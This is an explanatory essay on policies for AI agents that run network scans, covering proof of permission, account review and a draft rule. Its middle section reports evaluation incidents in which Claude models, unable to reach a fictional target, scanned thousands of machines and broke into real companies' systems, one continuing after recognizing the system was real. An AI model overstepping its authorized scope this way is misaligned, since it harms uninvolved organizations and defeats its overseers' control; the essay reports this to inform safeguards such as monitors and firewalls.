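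A user who names an organization without mentioning permission may work there, be a customer worried about its security, or want to break in. The system can ask which. It can also suggest searching scan data that several companies already collect, which sends nothing new to the organization's machines. Attackers use such data too, so this reduces the risk of disrupting equipment more than the risk of a later attack.

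The last request names no target in advance, so no owner could have agreed to the attack. It resembles Linder and colleagues' most extreme sample request. A legitimate tester can almost always rewrite the request to name the systems the client has approved.

### Checking permission

A pasted letter is weak evidence because anyone can write a convincing one in seconds with AI. The system should still read it, because a real letter usually gives the addresses, the dates, the permitted methods and the name of someone with authority. The system can compare the addresses with public records of who holds them, although small companies often rent their addresses, so the records may name only the internet provider.

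Such a check is better at catching mistakes than lies, because a forger can consult the same records before writing the letter. An honest tester who mistypes one digit of an address may be about to scan a stranger's machine, and a careful system can prevent that.

Other evidence is harder to invent, but each kind proves something slightly different from permission.

| Evidence | What it supports | How it can mislead |
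|---|---|---|
| Private address range | The scan will stay on an internal network | The user may be a guest on that network, or an intruder |
| Control of a domain name | The user can change the domain's settings | The domain may point to machines that belong to someone else |
| Published bug bounty scope | The organization allows some testing by outsiders | It may forbid automated scanning or exclude some systems |
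| Signed attestation | The user has formally promised that the owner agrees | The promise may be false |

Private addresses, such as those beginning with 192.168, work only within an internal network. If the user will run the scan at home, these addresses are good evidence that no outsider will receive the probes. They are less reassuring when an agent is running on a machine inside a company, because mapping the internal network is a natural next step for someone who has just broken in. The agent may notice the difference if it finds 3,000 machines on what was supposed to be a home network.

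A user can prove control of a domain by adding a code chosen by the AI company to the domain's public records, which takes a few minutes and is hard to fake. The code doesn't prove control of the machine at the domain's address, because anyone can point a domain they own at somebody else's machine. Asking the user to place a file on the machine itself is a better check. Anthropic uses a similar check when customers who reach its models through a cloud provider apply for verified access. They have to run a command to show that they administer the cloud account. The same method could show that the servers in an account are the user's to scan.

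A published bug bounty scope is an unusual form of permission because the AI system can read it at its source and it covers people the organization doesn't know. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows testing within the scope of such a programme without the owner's individual agreement. The AI system still has to read the whole page on the organization's own website, since a programme may allow tests of one web application and forbid scans of everything else.

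A signed attestation doesn't prove permission, but it exposes a liar to consequences, which matters much more if the company knows who signed it. For work on a client's network, the strongest practical evidence combines a verified testing firm, a written list of addresses, and confirmation from the client, either sent from its own domain or made by placing a file on one of the listed machines. A hospital with a technology department could do this in an afternoon, but a dental practice with no such staff might find it difficult.

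### Explaining a scanner and running one

Security courses teach scanning, and the common tools are free and have good manuals. An explanation therefore adds little to what the user could learn elsewhere, and the user still has to choose a target and run the scan. A company can judge the answer as it would a supplier's product, by its purpose and by what the user has revealed.

When an AI system runs the scan, the availability of manuals no longer reduces the harm, because the target's owners receive the same traffic whether or not the user could have sent it. Linder and colleagues suggest that some organizations may allow AI systems to help with scans but not to run them. That rule would be simple to apply, but it would stop an administrator from using an agent to inventory the company's own machines each week. Asking for stronger evidence before running a scan would preserve that use.

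The authorization standard should be stricter for running a scan than for explaining one. The system can explain unless something suggests that the network's owner hasn't agreed, but before it scans anything outside a home network, it should have positive evidence that the owner has. Severity also needs more attention when an agent runs the scan, because a fast scan can knock a fragile device offline before anyone notices. An agent that has only addresses can't identify which pumps are connected to patients, as the hospital engineer can.

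Unlike a chatbot, an agent can see which network it is on and read the organization's name in a reply, and it can stop when the name is wrong. But three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 show that an agent may not draw the right conclusion from such evidence.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into fictional companies. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where to look. The machines were connected to the internet by mistake, and one fictional company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't easily reach the fictional target, attacked the real company instead, and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. The model eventually recognized that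 the system was real, but this didn't make it stop.

In another test, a research model that couldn't reach its target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application. It stopped after concluding that the machine was real and unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic says its usual filters, which it had removed for these tests, would have blocked the attacks. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything.

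The models had in effect been told that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Checking the user's identity would not have corrected this, because the people running the tests were who they claimed to be and thought the targets were fictional.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to list the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network access in every prompt. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also recommends phrasing limits as instructions, such as "Do not access the internet", which still apply if someone has connected the machine by mistake. In that case "you have no internet access" would be false, and the model may treat whatever it reaches as part of a simulation. Testers should also check that the task is possible, because an agent that can't reach its target tends to look for another way.

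Written limits work only if the model obeys them, so Anthropic wants a separate monitor to check each run against the permitted scope and end any that goes outside it. OpenAI advises its security customers to also enforce the scope through permission settings. For scanning, the simplest control is a firewall that lets the agent's probes reach only the approved addresses. The firewall can't verify that the owner approved those addresses, but it stops the agent from scanning any others.

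### Harm spread over several requests

An administrator might ask an AI system to list the machines on a network, identify their software, say which versions have known flaws, and then rank the machines by how urgently they need fixing. All four requests are ordinary, but someone planning an attack could use the final ranking as a list of targets.

A system that judges each request separately can miss a danger that comes from combining the answers, even if it judges every request correctly. Linder and colleagues note that identifying every request from the same attacker wouldn't be enough if the company still evaluated them one at a time.

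Reviewing the whole account helps because it shows the pattern of targets, which no single request reveals. A consultant may scan five clients repeatedly and help each one fix its problems, while another account may search 400 unrelated organizations for the same flaw and never ask how to repair it. The reviewer can also compare the addresses a tester scanned with the tester's approved list.

The pattern can still mislead, because a security company that warns hospitals about exposed equipment would also search hundreds of organizations for one flaw. Suppose 100,000 accounts use an AI system for scanning, and 50 of them belong to attackers. If a review flags 45 of the attackers and only 1% of the honest accounts, it will also flag about 1,000 honest users. Fewer than one in 20 flagged accounts will belong to an attacker. The AI company should therefore question the user or have a person review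 the case before closing a flagged account.

Anthropic requires human review of automated safety flags by default in its verified access program. Keeping records for these reviews creates a privacy risk, since records of scans describe weaknesses in the systems of users' clients. Account review can also miss activity that is split across accounts or companies. Anthropic forbids people to spread malicious activity across several accounts, but it can't enforce the ban until it discovers that the accounts are connected. If an attacker uses one company's model to find machines and another company's to write the exploit, each company sees only one of the two steps.

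### A draft rule for scanning

This rule is an inference from the law, the research customs and the five cases. No company has adopted it.

1. Explain how scanning works, help write ordinary commands and interpret the results, unless the conversation shows that the owner of the target hasn't agreed.
2. Run a gentle scan of a home-sized private network if the user says it is theirs. Treat a larger internal network as if it were public.
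3. Run any other scan only with evidence of permission that covers the particular addresses, such as control of the machines, a published policy that allows scanning, or a client's confirmation to a verified tester. Block the agent from every other address.
4. Run an Internet-wide survey only for a verified team that limits its rate, identifies itself and honours opt-outs.
5. Treat any attempt to log in or use an exploit as a separate act that needs its own permission. Refuse to attack whatever a scan happens to find.
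6. Review the targets and requests across an account, and ask for an explanation before suspending it unless the danger is immediate.

An intruder in a small clinic's network could tell the agent that its dozen machines are a home network, and the agent would map them. A dishonest tester could persuade a client to approve a scan, then sell the results. Anyone for whom the agent won't run a scan could still use the explanation it gives to run a free scanner on a stranger's network, and the AI company would not see the scan.

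Under the rule, the agent would also refuse a technician whose client is a dental practice where nobody can place a file on the server. A student with a sound plan for a survey would have to find a research group to sponsor it. If someone suspected that a hospital had left a server exposed, the agent couldn't confirm it before they warned the hospital, unless the hospital had published a policy allowing such checks.
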